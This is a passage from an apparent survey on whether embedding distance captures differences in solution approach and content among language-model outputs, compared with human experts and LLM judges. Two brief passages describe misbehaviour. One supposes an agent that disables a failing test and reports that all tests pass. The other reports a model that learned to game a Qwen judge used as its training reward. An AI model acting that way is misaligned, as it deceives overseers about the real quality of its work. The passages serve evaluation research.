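Even here, the boundary between methods isn't perfectly sharp. Stewart's theorem follows from applying the law of cosines to two smaller triangles, and the bisector formula follows from Stewart's theorem, so a strict reader might count all four solutions as one method. Solutions with the same method can also contradict each other. Some solutions to this problem correctly place the right angle at B, but two place it at A. The mistake doesn't affect the answer because no later step uses it, and a label for the approach doesn't record it.

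### Where embedding distance and human labels part

To get human labels, Lee, Kim and colleagues chose 80 pairs of solutions, four for each of 20 problems. By their own reading, the two solutions took the same approach in two of the four pairs and different approaches in the other two. Two of 17 annotators, all with engineering-related degrees, judged each pair independently. Their judgments matched on 64 pairs, where guessing would give about 40, and the researchers settled the other 16.

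Embedding distance, computed with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, sometimes placed solutions that use the same method far apart and solutions that use different methods close together. Bigram distance, which compares sequences of two tokens, made the same kinds of errors. In one example, solutions A and B both use the discriminant, the expression that shows how many real roots a quadratic equation has, but their algebra differs. Solution C uses another method in notation similar to B's. Both measures put A and B farther apart than B and C.

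Lee, Kim and colleagues identify two causes. One is that most correct solutions share some text whatever their approach, such as restated conditions and common set-up steps. Both measures were worse at separating approaches on the half of the problems where solutions shared more words. Each half had only ten problems, so this result is tentative.

The other cause is paraphrase. The researchers rewrote solutions without changing the approach, for example by turning $y=mx+b$ into $mx-y+b=0$. Even these small changes moved same-approach pairs farther apart than different-approach pairs. But the different-approach pairs kept their original wording, so rewriting added distance only to the same-approach pairs. The test shows that paraphrase can affect the distance more than approach does, much as shared wording can affect it more than stance does. It doesn't show that the distance contains no information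 about approach. Rewriting both kinds of pair would have tested that.

### Three tiers of solution sets

For a larger test, Lee, Kim and colleagues kept 469 problems for which GPT-5.2 could propose at least three distinct approaches that a smaller model could carry out. Three models then wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and GPT-5.2 grouped the correct ones by approach.

The judge matched the human reference labels on 85% of the 80 pairs. It disagreed with the labels on only two of the 64 pairs where the annotators had agreed, so it must have matched the researchers' decision on only six of the 16 disputed pairs. The judge is therefore reliable on clear cases but not on borderline ones. It was instructed to merge approaches when in doubt, which may account for some of its disagreements with the labels.

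The researchers used the judge's groups to build pairs of equal-sized sets, where one set contained one more approach than the other. A measure passes a comparison if it gives the set with more approaches the higher diversity score, so guessing would pass half the time. For measures that compare two texts, a set's score is the average distance between its solutions. In the main test, each set had four solutions, spread as evenly as possible over the approaches, and there were 500 comparisons per problem.

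The test covered embedding distance, bigram distance, Self-BLEU (which counts shared word sequences), Distinct-Equations (the share of equations that are unique) and a step-based measure from *Reasoning Path Divergence* (Ju, Qin and colleagues, 2025). All five did well on tier 1, where one set had a single approach and the other had two. Their scores dropped substantially on tier 2 (two approaches against three) and tier 3 (three against four). The pattern was the same for all three models and for a set of harder problems from OlympiadBench. The paper plots the scores as bars without exact values.

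Lee, Kim and colleagues conclude that the measures detect coarse contrasts but not finer ones. However, some of the drop follows from the design, because four solutions form six pairs, and the number of pairs with different approaches changes much more in tier 1 than in the other tiers. The last column below is based on the assumptions that two solutions with different approaches are on average one standard deviation farther apart than two with the same approach, and that distances vary independently and follow a normal distribution.

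| Tier | Approaches in the two sets | Different-approach pairs, out of six | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 and 4 | 88% |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 4 and 5 | 61% |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | 5 and 6 | 61% |

The measure in this example is equally sensitive to approach in every tier, but its success falls from 88% to 61% because the difference it has to detect is four times smaller. To reach 90% on tiers 2 and 3, different-approach pairs would have to lie about 4.4 standard deviations farther apart. Errors in the judge's labels would push the scores further towards 50%. The drop is therefore weak evidence that measures become less sensitive as sets become more varied, but it does show that the measures are too noisy to detect whether a model has found one more method.

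A direct comparison of pairs avoids this problem. Lee, Kim and colleagues checked how often a different-approach pair was farther apart than a same-approach pair. Embedding distance was the weakest of three measures for all three models, and bigram distance was the strongest for two. This is the more damaging result for embedding distance, because a simple count of shared token pairs did better without an encoder.

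### Four other encoders

To check whether the failure was specific to Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the researchers repeated the tier test with two general encoders, BGE-M3 and one from OpenAI, and two trained on code, from Nomic and Jina. They chose code encoders as the closest specialised alternative because few mathematical encoders accept long texts. Embedding distance still performed worse on tiers 2 and 3 with all four encoders.

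So changing the encoder doesn't fix the measure, which fits the earlier evidence that encoders tend to make the same errors. But by the arithmetic above, any encoder with a moderate signal should show a drop, so this result doesn't show whether one of the four is clearly better than the others. Repeating the comparison of pairs with each encoder would be more informative.

### Counting approaches with the judge

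Lee, Kim and colleagues' alternative to a distance is to count the judge's groups. If a model has produced $M$ correct solutions in groups of sizes $n_1,n_2,\dots$, the expected number of approaches in a random sample of $N$ of them is

$$\sum_i\left(1-\frac{\binom{M-n_i}{N}}{\binom{M}{N}}\right).$$

The fraction is the probability that a sample misses group $i$ entirely. For 20 solutions in groups of 17, 2 and 1, a sample of 16 contains 2.77 approaches on average. This count, which they call coverage, doesn't change when a model rewords its solutions, as long as the judge ignores the rewording.

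They also measured coverage in models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers to practice problems. This training reduced coverage from 2.30 to 1.79 in a 3-billion-parameter model and from 1.96 to 1.76 in a 7-billion-parameter model. Adding a reward for embedding diversity raised coverage to 1.85 in the smaller model but lowered it to 1.51 in the larger. If embedding distance closely reflected differences in approach, the added reward should have raised coverage in both. A method that rewarded textual variety increased that variety during training, but 80.6% of the increase came from solutions with the same approach.

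Using a judge as the reward also failed. The researchers trained the smaller model with an open Qwen judge, and coverage measured by that judge fell 18% from the untrained model. Measured by GPT-5.2, which was not used in training, coverage fell 38%, below its level after ordinary training. The model had apparently learned to write solutions that only the Qwen judge classified as different. A judge can be a good measure until someone trains a model against it, so an evaluator should keep at least one judge out of training.

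Lee, Kim and colleagues compared equal-sized sets of candidate solutions and found that the sets with more approaches gave better final results under three ways of combining or selecting answers. This supports the idea that differences in approach matter, using an outcome that doesn't depend on how alike two solutions look.

### Embedding the steps

Whole solutions contain much shared set-up, so an evaluator might embed a summary of the steps instead. In Ju and colleagues' measure, a language model (Qwen3-14B) reduces each solution to three to five steps, described without specific numbers, and an encoder embeds each step. If the shorter list has steps $\mathbf{a}_1,\dots,\mathbf{a}_m$ and the longer has steps $\mathbf{b}_j$, the distance is

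$$D=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\min_j\left(1-\cos(\mathbf{a}_i,\mathbf{b}_j)\right).$$

Each step in the shorter list is compared only with its closest match in the longer one, so a more detailed account of the same method stays close to the shorter solution. But a solution that includes the shorter one's method and then adds a second method also stays close to it. The order of the steps has no effect on the distance.

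Ju and colleagues took 100 problems with at least ten solutions each, used several methods to pick the most different pair of solutions for each problem, and had a judge decide whether the two solutions used different strategies. The judge had agreed with human labels on 78 of 100 pairs. It marked 82% of the pairs that differed as different, but also 26% of those that did not. The last column below corrects for both error rates.

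| Way of choosing the pair | Judge found different strategies | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 27% | 2% |
| Embedding distance between whole solutions | 40% | 25% |
| Choice by a language model | 44% | 32% |
| Embedding distance between summaries | 48% | 39% |
| Step-based distance | 53% | 48% |

The correction is rough because annotators selected the 100 labelled pairs, and the judge's error rates may differ on other pairs. Still, whole-solution distance seems to contain some information about strategy, and summarising seems to help. Step matching beat summary embedding by five points, but this is a difference of five problems, too few to establish that matching steps is better. The judge also read Qwen3-14B's summaries, which could favour the measures based on them.

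One of Ju and colleagues' examples asks for the largest $a$ for which $ax=x^3+1$ has a real solution. One solution finds the critical points of $(x^3+1)/x$, and the other looks for the point where the line $y=ax$ touches the curve $y=x^3+1$. The distance between the whole solutions was 0.016, close to the median for all pairs, while the step-based distance was larger than about 90% of its scores. Ju and colleagues consider the strategies fundamentally different, but both use a derivative to find where two roots merge, so a cautious judge might merge them. (The problem has no answer as stated, because a cubic equation has a real solution for every $a$. Two different methods can thus share a mistake.)

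In Lee, Kim and colleagues' comparison of pairs, the step-based measure did better than embedding distance but had no overall advantage over bigram distance. This is compatible with Ju and colleagues' results, because they didn't include word overlap among their ways of choosing a pair. Extracting steps is a promising way to improve embedding distance, but it requires a language model, and there is little evidence so far that it beats bigram distance, which takes much less compute.

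### Training an encoder on mathematics

A specialised encoder could learn to ignore notation. *Does My Embedding Reflect That $A = B$?* (2026) fine-tunes two encoders on 118,334 mathematical statements, each in several forms, including ordinary language and Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Some rewordings change variable names and other superficial details. This training should reduce the effect of paraphrase, but it concerns equivalence between statements rather than between solution methods. Two solutions to one problem restate the same conditions and reach the same result even when their methods differ, so an encoder that recognises equivalence more reliably might place them closer together.

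Embeddings trained on solutions are more relevant. *Towards Generalizable Representations of Mathematical Solution Strategies* (Pradhan, Prihar and Ottmar, 2026) trained embeddings on the full sequences of steps students took in algebra problems. The embeddings could predict which actions a student used and how efficient the solution was, and diversity measures derived from them correlated with later learning. This is good evidence that a vector can contain information about strategy. It is weaker evidence that the plain distance between two written solutions measures a difference in strategy, since algebraic steps have a much more regular form than a chatbot's prose.

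The form of the input may matter more than the choice of encoder. *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* (2026) found that how researchers represented students' solutions had a clearer effect than which good encoder they used. Even with better transcription, high similarity did not reliably indicate that two solutions deserved the same score. This evidence concerns scores rather than solution methods, but it is another reason to change the text before changing the encoder.

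A fairer test of the trained-encoder reply would adapt the contrast that Blair and colleagues used for stance, by comparing solutions that use the same method in different notation with solutions that use different methods in similar notation. Lee, Kim and colleagues have released their 469 problems, which could be used for this test.

### Comparing the plans of agents

An evaluator who compares AI agents has a similar problem. Suppose two agents must make a failing software test pass, and one corrects the program while the other disables the test. Their logs share the task description, file contents and command format, and both may end with a report that all tests pass. The embedding distance between the logs could easily be small, even though this difference in behaviour matters most. The distance could be larger between the logs of two agents that both correct the program, if one explains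 every step and the other writes almost nothing.

An alternative to measuring embedding distance is to classify the solutions by strategy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares the strategies in models' solutions with a reference set of human ones, and counts valid strategies outside that set separately. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) assigns each solution several strategies from a library of 30 templates, so an evaluator can see which ones two solutions share. *How Diversely Can Language Models Solve Problems?*, by Lee, Chon and colleagues, uses language models to group computer programs by algorithm. All three methods identify how solutions differ, which a distance cannot do, but someone has to decide in advance how fine the categories should be.

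The failure rate in mathematics shouldn't be generalized to other kinds of disagreement. Two correct solutions to a problem share their conclusion and much of their content, but agents with different plans often open different files or produce different results, which embeddings may detect. An agent's description of its plan may also not match what it did, a problem that mathematics mostly avoids. Where the log records actions, an evaluator should classify those actions and use the agent's explanation only as supporting evidence.

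## Comparison with human experts' judgments

The people who labelled pairs of mathematical solutions had a definition of "approach", but most open-ended answers have no such definition. A researcher who wants to check a distance against human judgment therefore has to ask people directly which answers differ in substance. In *IDEAlign*, Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026) asked experienced teachers. The texts, written by teachers and language models, were notes on what students understood in a maths lesson and feedback on students' essays. Disagreement here means a difference in content, either in the notes' conclusions about the students or in the revisions suggested in the feedback.

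### Why experts pick the odd one out

Nam and colleagues showed experts three texts, A, B and C, about the same lesson or essay and asked which was most different in its ideas, regardless of tone, style and length. An expert who picks C implies that A and B are the closest pair, without having to decide how close they are. The more obvious method would be to ask experts to rate the similarity of two texts from 1 to 7, but people use such scales differently, so one expert's 5 may be another's 3.

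The drawback is that experts must choose even when all three texts make the same point or each makes a different one, so some choices will be nearly arbitrary. Nam and colleagues therefore also asked the experts how difficult each triplet was.

The choices become a probability distribution by counting. If experts judge a triplet four times and pick C three times and A once, the distribution is 0.25 for A, 0 for B and 0.75 for C. A language model can answer the same question several times, which gives a distribution in the same way. An encoder only supplies a similarity $s$ for each pair, so Nam and colleagues assume that a text's chance of not being picked is proportional to its total similarity to the other two. Their formula simplifies to

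$$\hat{P}(A)=\frac{s_{BC}}{s_{AB}+s_{AC}+s_{BC}}.$$

A is likely to be the odd one out if B and C are close. The score of a measure is the Hellinger distance between its distribution $Q$ and the experts' distribution $P$,

$$H(P,Q)=\sqrt{1-\sum_i\sqrt{p_i q_i}},$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

For the triplet above, suppose an encoder gives cosines of 0.90 for A and B, 0.86 for B and C, and 0.84 for A and C. These add up to 2.60, so the predicted probability for C is 0.90/2.60, or 0.346. The table compares this encoder with some alternatives.

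| | A | B | C | Hellinger distance from experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | |
| Encoder | 0.331 | 0.323 | 0.346 | 0.450 |
| Same encoder, with 0.80 subtracted from each cosine | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.337 |
| Judge that answers C four times and A once | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.042 |
| Uniform guess | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.460 |

The encoder puts the three texts in the experts' order, yet it scores little better than a uniform guess. Subtracting 0.80 from every cosine doesn't change the order, but it lowers the Hellinger distance to 0.337. Texts about the same lesson tend to have similar cosines, so this conversion will make almost any encoder look uninformative. A Hellinger distance close to that of a uniform guess therefore doesn't show that an encoder has the wrong order.

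### Results on two education tasks

For the reasoning task, ten maths educators made 640 choices among notes on four lesson transcripts. For the feedback task, seven English teachers made 458 choices among comments on 18 essays. In both tasks, the texts averaged about 140 words.

In an earlier preprint of *IDEAlign*, Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2025) scored the measures by rank correlation, which isn't affected by cosine similarities being bunched close together. They defined the experts' similarity for each pair of texts as the share of triplets containing both in which experts picked neither as the odd one out. They then correlated these similarities with each measure's. The table shows the published Hellinger distances (lower is better) and the preprint's correlations (higher is better).

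| Measure | Reasoning, Hellinger | Feedback, Hellinger | Reasoning, correlation | Feedback, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.650 | 0.493 | | |
| Word overlap (BLEU) | 0.650 | 0.449 | 0.360 | 0.373 |
| 16 encoders | 0.650 to 0.653 | 0.481 to 0.490 | −0.071 to 0.133 | 0.195 to 0.563 |
| Encoders, leading components removed | 0.665 to 0.699 | 0.485 to 0.586 | −0.169 to 0.156 | −0.129 to 0.212 |
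| Topic model (LDA) | 0.639 | 0.476 | 0.278 | 0.155 |
| Topic model (BERTopic) | 0.619 | 0.495 | 0.491 | 0.416 |
| GPT-4.1, scoring pairs | 0.624 | 0.452 | 0.558 | 0.555 |
| GPT-4.1, picking the odd one out | 0.541 | 0.374 | 0.683 | 0.618 |

The two topic models describe each text as a mixture of topics and compare the mixtures. Removing leading components centers the embeddings and also removes the few directions along which they vary most.

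On the reasoning task, the encoders failed on both Hellinger distance and rank correlation. Crowded cosines could explain the Hellinger distances, but not rank correlations of at most 0.133. Removing leading components usually spreads the cosines out, but here it made the Hellinger distances worse, as it would if the order was mostly wrong. The encoders' similarities correlated moderately to strongly with one another even though they matched the experts' judgments poorly. Word overlap did better than any of the encoders.

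The encoders did much better on the feedback task. The best, a large OpenAI encoder, had a correlation of 0.563, about the same as GPT-4.1 when it also scored pairs. One possible reason is that teachers who want different revisions use different words, such as "comma" and "paragraph order", while notes on one lesson all describe the same dialogue. That would fit the results on participants' votes, where shared vocabulary helped encoders predict agreement.

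For the feedback data, Nam and colleagues also tried keeping only the leading components. This lowered the Hellinger distance to between 0.415 and 0.480, better than a uniform guess for every encoder. In the preprint, however, the same kind of processing gave correlations between 0.07 and 0.16, well below those of the unprocessed embeddings. It's not clear why the two versions disagree, so recommending the method would be premature.

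Nam and colleagues suspected that style was distorting the encoders' similarity scores. They took the two reasoning notes with the lowest average similarity and rewrote both more formally. The similarity between them rose by between 17% and 82%, depending on the encoder, while one judge's score rose by 5% and another's fell by 2%. The rise in similarity is consistent with the earlier evidence on style, but it comes from one pair of notes, and the rewriting also changed some content. For example, one original note describes students counting tens "by 1's, 2's and 3's" and identifies the count as the exponent. The formal version has them counting powers of ten.

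### How large the judge's advantage is

Nam and colleagues report that the judge reduced Hellinger distance by 11% to 18% compared with other methods, but they don't say exactly which methods. The percentages don't measure how many more choices the judge got right. In their main results, the judge's distance was 13% lower than that of the best alternative on reasoning (0.541 against 0.619) and 17% lower on feedback (0.374 against 0.449). It was 10% lower than that of the best processed encoder on feedback (0.415).

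Much of this advantage depends on how the judge answers. When GPT-4.1 scored pairs and its scores were converted the same way as the cosines, its Hellinger distances were slightly worse than BERTopic's on reasoning and BLEU's on feedback. Correlations give a fairer comparison, and by that measure a judge scoring pairs was far better than every encoder on reasoning but no better than the best encoder on feedback.

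The judge also falls well short of the experts. GPT-4.1 matched the experts' majority choice on 71% to 73% of the reasoning triplets they found easy, depending on which of two sets of published figures is used. On difficult triplets, it matched only 35% to 44% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Giving it information about the lesson or essay didn't help, and on feedback this raised the Hellinger distance from 0.374 to 0.455. Nam and colleagues recommend using the judge to sort material before experts review it, which seems right. GPT-4.1 identified 87% of the notes that experts most often singled out on reasoning, but only 62% on feedback.

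The published version doesn't report how well the experts agreed with one another, but the preprint has a partial substitute. Nam and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples from the experts' choices and recomputed the ranking of pairs. The rankings correlated at 0.906 for feedback and 0.812 for reasoning, while the judge's correlations were 0.618 for feedback and 0.683 for reasoning. Resampling measures how stable the pooled ranking is, and the samples share many of the same choices, so two separate panels of teachers would probably agree less closely.

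### Where embedding similarity works well

Embeddings do better on a different task. In *CHECKEMBED* (Besta, Paleari and colleagues, 2024), a program sends a language model the same question several times, embeds each whole answer and computes the cosine similarity of every pair. The model is probably reliable on that question if the answers are all alike, and the answers are probably made up if they vary.

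The main test used 238 short biographies written by GPT-3. People had marked each sentence as accurate, slightly inaccurate or badly inaccurate, and the average of these marks gave each biography an accuracy score. Across six encoders, the similarity among repeated answers had a rank correlation of 0.726 to 0.762 with this score. SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method that checks each sentence for contradictions with the other answers, reached 0.738 but took more than 30 times as long. Even two answers per biography gave correlations between 0.61 and 0.69, and using more than eight brought little improvement.

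GPT-4o as a judge reached only 0.394, but it saw a single biography, whereas the embedding method could use the variation among many. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that repeated answers are informative than that encoders are better judges than language models.

Besta and colleagues also had language models extract defined terms from legal documents and compared the replies with a human expert's list. In their examples, when ten replies were very similar, they were also close to the expert's list. Replies with unusually low similarity were poor, and some contained only one term.

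Other tests set limits on the result. The method almost perfectly separated passages with the same meaning from passages with different meanings, but the passages with different meanings described different things altogether, so topic was enough to tell them apart. In summaries of legal texts with deliberate factual errors, the scores became clearly lower only after more than five errors. And on RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied documents, the method's precision was about what it would have been if it had put every answer in the same class. (For one of the three tasks, it seems to have done nearly that, with a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.36.)

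Biographies suit the method because a person has only one birthplace and one career. Accurate answers therefore have to share most of their content, while invented ones can differ in many ways. A difference in any direction is evidence of error, so the evaluator doesn't need to know which part of the vector encodes the birthplace. All the answers also come from one model and one prompt, so their style and length vary less than those of answers from different chatbots. The part of the distance due to style and length stays roughly constant, and most of the rest reflects differences in content.

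Teachers' notes on a lesson have neither advantage. Two good notes may describe different moments in different styles, and the experts care about only some of these differences. Comparing chatbots on a contested question, as an auditor might, is more like comparing these notes. Comparing one chatbot's repeated answers to a factual question is more like the first case, although a model that makes the same mistake every time will still look reliable.

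### Comparing an encoder's space with analysts' distinctions

Experts can also lay out a whole set of texts at once. In *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations* (Rystrøm, Burgos-Thorsen and colleagues, 2026), an expert arranges 20 statements on a flat canvas, placing similar ones close together. The axes have no labels, so experts use whatever distinctions they find important. One arrangement yields 3,420 comparisons of the form "is B or C closer to A?", though these overlap heavily because they all come from the same 190 distances between pairs of statements.

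Two panels of six took part. The first, mostly staff of a Danish think tank, arranged statements about responsible AI and about the future of welfare. The second consisted of doctoral students, who arranged descriptions of how US federal agencies use AI. Rystrøm and colleagues then checked how often the arrangements agreed on which of two statements was closer to a third. They converted the share of agreement into

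$$\alpha=2P(\text{agreement})-1,$$

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement, and averaged it over increasingly strict requirements for how clearly an expert had separated the two statements.

The best of 32 encoders agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with one another. The gap in $\alpha$ was 26.9 points for responsible AI, 18.2 for welfare and 16.1 for the US data. For responsible AI, the experts' $\alpha$ was about 0.65, which means they agreed with one another on roughly 82% of comparisons and with the best encoder on roughly 69%. The encoder's output clearly reflects part of the experts' judgment, but it disagrees with an expert nearly twice as often as a second expert would.

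The gap between experts and encoders may be somewhat overstated, because the comparisons between two experts were easier on average. Those comparisons included only cases where both experts had clearly separated the statements, whereas comparisons between an encoder and an expert required only the expert to have done so.

The best encoder can confuse different concerns about AI. One statement warns that AI offers "constructed truths" tailored to the individual. An expert placed it near a complaint that fabricated content is too easy to produce, and far from a worry that AI will reinforce old stereotypes. The encoder did the opposite. All three statements concern harm from AI, but the first two are about manipulation and the third is about bias inherited from the past, and these problems call for different policies. An auditor who used this encoder to cluster chatbots' answers could easily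 group answers that raise different concerns and report a consensus.

General benchmarks help only partly in choosing an encoder. The ranking of encoders by agreement with experts correlated at 0.62 with their ranking on the Danish part of a large public leaderboard, where the encoder that agreed most with the experts was only 14th. For encoders that accept a written instruction, changing it raised $\alpha$ by at most 0.08. Encoders that agreed more with the experts also tended to reproduce the experts' clusters better on the Danish data ($\rho=0.86$), but both measures come from the same arrangements, so this is weaker confirmation than it looks.

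The exercise is practical for an auditor because six people arranging a sample of chatbots' answers for half a day would produce enough comparisons to choose an encoder for that topic. The same data could train a projection like the one Blair and colleagues learned from votes.

### Human agreement as a ceiling

If experts disagree about which text is the odd one out, no measure can match them all. Suppose that on every triplet 70% of experts pick one text and 15% pick each of the others. A measure that always picks the most popular text will match a randomly chosen expert 70% of the time, which is the highest rate any measure can achieve. A researcher who doesn't know this limit might conclude from the score that the measure is mediocre.

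Two experts chosen at random would agree even less often, with probability $0.70^2+2\times0.15^2=0.535$. So agreement between pairs of experts isn't a strict upper limit. A measure that tracks the consensus can exceed it by avoiding individual experts' quirks. For example, Rystrøm and colleagues combined all the arrangements into a single map and scored it as they scored the encoders. On the US data, the map agreed with individual experts better than the experts agreed with one another, and the best encoder scored 29.9 points below the map. On the Danish data, the map did worse than the experts but still scored about 14 points above the best encoder. The map had the advantage of being fitted to the arrangements it was tested on.

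The ceiling also changes how to read the Hellinger distances on the reasoning task. A uniform guess scores $\sqrt{1-1/\sqrt{3}}=0.650$ when all the experts' weight is on one text. The published figure for a uniform guess is also 0.650, with a standard error of zero, so every comparison must have used such a distribution, probably one expert's single choice. With the 70–15–15 split, a measure that predicted exactly these probabilities would average 0.518 against single choices, and one that always picked the favourite would average 0.30. No measure can therefore average zero, and the judge's 0.541 is closer to the best possible score than it appears. The scoring also favours confident predictions over accurate predictions of how experts divide, which is another disadvantage for encoders whose cosine similarities are close together.

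For ratings, there is a standard formula. If each expert's rating is the true similarity plus an independent error, and two experts' ratings correlate at $\rho$, then even a perfect measure has a correlation of only $\sqrt{\rho}$ with one expert. With the average of $k$ experts, the limit is

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}}.$$

If experts' ratings correlate with each other at $\rho=0.5$, the limit on an encoder's correlation is 0.71 with one expert's ratings and 0.91 with the average of five experts' ratings. An encoder that correlates at 0.5 with one expert's ratings has reached 70% of the limit if experts correlate at 0.5, but only 53% if they correlate at 0.9. Researchers can calculate this limit if at least two experts rate every text, and can raise it by averaging ratings from more experts.

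## Comparison with LLM judges' scores

Panels of experts are expensive, so researchers more often check embedding distance against an LLM judge. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) did this on an unusually large scale in *One Model, Many Modes*. Their method for making language models' creative answers more original draws at random from ten system prompts (standing instructions that precede a user's request). They wanted to know whether cheap automatic measures would lead to the same conclusions as a judge.

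Chen and colleagues gave three small open models prompts from four collections, ranging from open-ended questions and creative writing to easy math problems. They sampled answers with five methods, including their own, so there were 60 combinations of model, collection and method. They collected 58,090 answers, in sets of ten per prompt. Gemini 3 Flash then scored each answer's novelty and each set's diversity from 1 to 5.

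Novelty here means departure from ten reference answers that the same model gave to the same prompt under ordinary sampling. The embedding measure of novelty is an answer's distance to the nearest reference, and the measure of diversity is the average distance within a set of answers, both computed with BGE-M3. A third measure, based on n-grams, is the fraction of an answer's words that are not part of any word sequence it shares with the comparison texts, averaged over sequence lengths from 5 to 12. Both novelty and diversity depend on how much answers to one prompt differ, though neither is the same as disagreement.

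The table gives the rank correlations with the judge.

| Level of comparison | Novelty, embedding | Novelty, n-grams | Diversity, embedding | Diversity, n-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means of the 60 conditions | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Single answers (novelty) or sets of ten (diversity) | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Within one prompt | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

For novelty, the judge and the encoder agree very closely on condition means but only weakly within a prompt. If the scores were continuous and normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.38 would mean that they agree on which of two answers is more novel about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement on diversity doesn't drop in the same way, but its last row still includes differences between methods, because it compares the sets that five methods produced for one prompt. The last row for novelty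 compares ten answers that one model produced by one method.

### Why averages agree better than single answers

Suppose that three methods each produce three answers, with these scores.

| Method | Judge's scores | Embedding distances | Mean score | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 0.11, 0.08, 0.11 | 2 | 0.10 |
| B | 2, 3, 4 | 0.21, 0.18, 0.21 | 3 | 0.20 |
| C | 3, 4, 5 | 0.31, 0.28, 0.31 | 4 | 0.30 |

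The three pairs of means lie on a straight line, so their correlation is 1. Across all nine answers the correlation is 0.70, and within each method it is zero. Either measure can therefore rank the methods, but the distance doesn't help identify the most unusual answer from method B.

More generally, suppose that a share $b$ of each measure's variance lies between conditions, where the two measures correlate at $\rho_b$, and that the rest lies within conditions, where they correlate at $\rho_w$. The means of $n$ answers then correlate at

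$$r_n=\frac{b\rho_b+(1-b)\rho_w/n}{b+(1-b)/n}.$$

With $b=0.1$, $\rho_b=1$ and $\rho_w=0.2$, the correlation is 0.28 for single answers and 0.93 for means of 100 answers. Each condition in Chen and colleagues' comparison averages about 970 answers, which removes almost all the variation particular to single answers. Averaging similarly helps an auditor who ranks chatbots by their mean distance over many questions, but not one who uses the distance to choose which answers to read.

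If a method changes all its answers in a conspicuous way, the change remains after averaging and may affect both measures. One of the five methods, verbalized sampling, has a model write several answers in one reply and give a probability for each. It had the highest embedding novelty in all 12 combinations of model and collection, but in 8 of them the judge rated its quality below 3, the minimum for doing the task competently. In one of those 8, its average novelty was 4.50 and its average quality was 1.13. Some of the agreement about novelty therefore comes from failed answers, which are easy to tell apart from ordinary ones, like the refusals in the audit of chatbots.

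The figure of 0.91 also includes some agreement by construction. Ordinary sampling is one of the five methods, and its answers are themselves the reference answers. Each of them has an embedding distance of zero from its nearest reference, and the judge gave them average novelty scores between 1.000 and 1.006. These 12 conditions therefore come last on both measures. If $\rho_{48}$ is the rank correlation across the other 48 conditions, the correlation across all 60 is approximately

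$$0.48+0.52\,\rho_{48}.$$

Even if the two measures were unrelated across the other 48 conditions, the overall correlation would be 0.48. An overall correlation of 0.91 implies a correlation of about 0.83 across those 48, which is still high. For single answers, Chen and colleagues report that the correlation drops from 0.79 to 0.70 without ordinary sampling.

### Disagreement among judges about diversity

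Diversity has no such built-in agreement, and its correlation on condition means is only 0.67. To check whether noise could explain this, Chen and colleagues repeatedly split the prompts in half and computed the condition means on each half. The two halves correlated at 0.969 or more for every measure. They conclude that each measure reliably captures a somewhat different aspect of diversity.

Part of the difference may come from the judge. Chen and colleagues had five judges score 95 sets of answers, which one model had produced using their method. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.654 for novelty and 0.392 for diversity. Gemini, the judge in the main comparison, agreed least with the others on diversity. Its rank correlations with them were between 0.36 and 0.44, and its scores were 0.62 to 1.16 points higher on average. Changing the judge can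 change a misalignment rate, and it could also change how valid an embedding measure of diversity appears. The encoder also made some difference to the correlation with the judge on condition means of diversity, which was 0.67 for BGE-M3, 0.58 for all-mpnet-base-v2 and 0.52 for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. For novelty, all three correlations were between 0.90 and 0.92.

LLM judges' scores and embedding distance can disagree about which of two methods produces more diverse outputs. In a small test with 19 prompts and a Mistral model, Chen and colleagues compared their method with one that picks ten system prompts with dissimilar embeddings. Their method scored 0.74 points higher on judged diversity but 0.029 lower on embedding diversity, and both differences were statistically significant. Without human ratings, there is no way to tell which measure was right.

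### How the range of distances affects the correlation

*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* found much closer agreement between embedding distance and LLM judges' ratings in a blinded check on single pairs of texts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 rated how similar in meaning the two texts were in 200 pairs of stretches of discussion, 40 from each of five distance ranges. Their ratings fell as distance rose, with a rank correlation of −0.861 for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.717 for Claude Opus 5. The two models' ratings correlated with each other at 0.782, so GPT-5.6 Sol's ratings matched the distances more closely than they matched Claude's ratings.

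The raters also scored how far the main topics overlapped, from 1 to 3. Their instructions stated that two excerpts can share a topic and still take different positions. For Claude, distance correlated about as strongly with topic overlap (−0.731) as with meaning. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it correlated less strongly with topic overlap (−0.751) than with meaning. It is therefore unclear how much of the agreement is due to topic alone.

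The high correlations depend on a wide range of distances. The five bands contain equal numbers of pairs, so the sample has about the same spread as all 1.1 million possible pairs. That spread is large because the discussions had no set topic and came from five models. In many pairs, the two texts were about different things, which both an encoder and a judge can easily detect. Answers to the same prompt share a topic, so their distances vary less and there is less for either measure to detect.

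We can estimate the effect on the correlation. Let $r$ be the strength of the correlation over the full range, ignoring its sign, and let $u$ be the standard deviation of distance in a narrower sample as a fraction of the full one. If ratings still change by the same amount per unit of distance, with the same scatter around the line, the correlation in the narrower sample is

$$r'=\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}.$$

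| Spread of distances | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full range | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Half | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| A quarter | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| A fifth | 0.32 | 0.20 |

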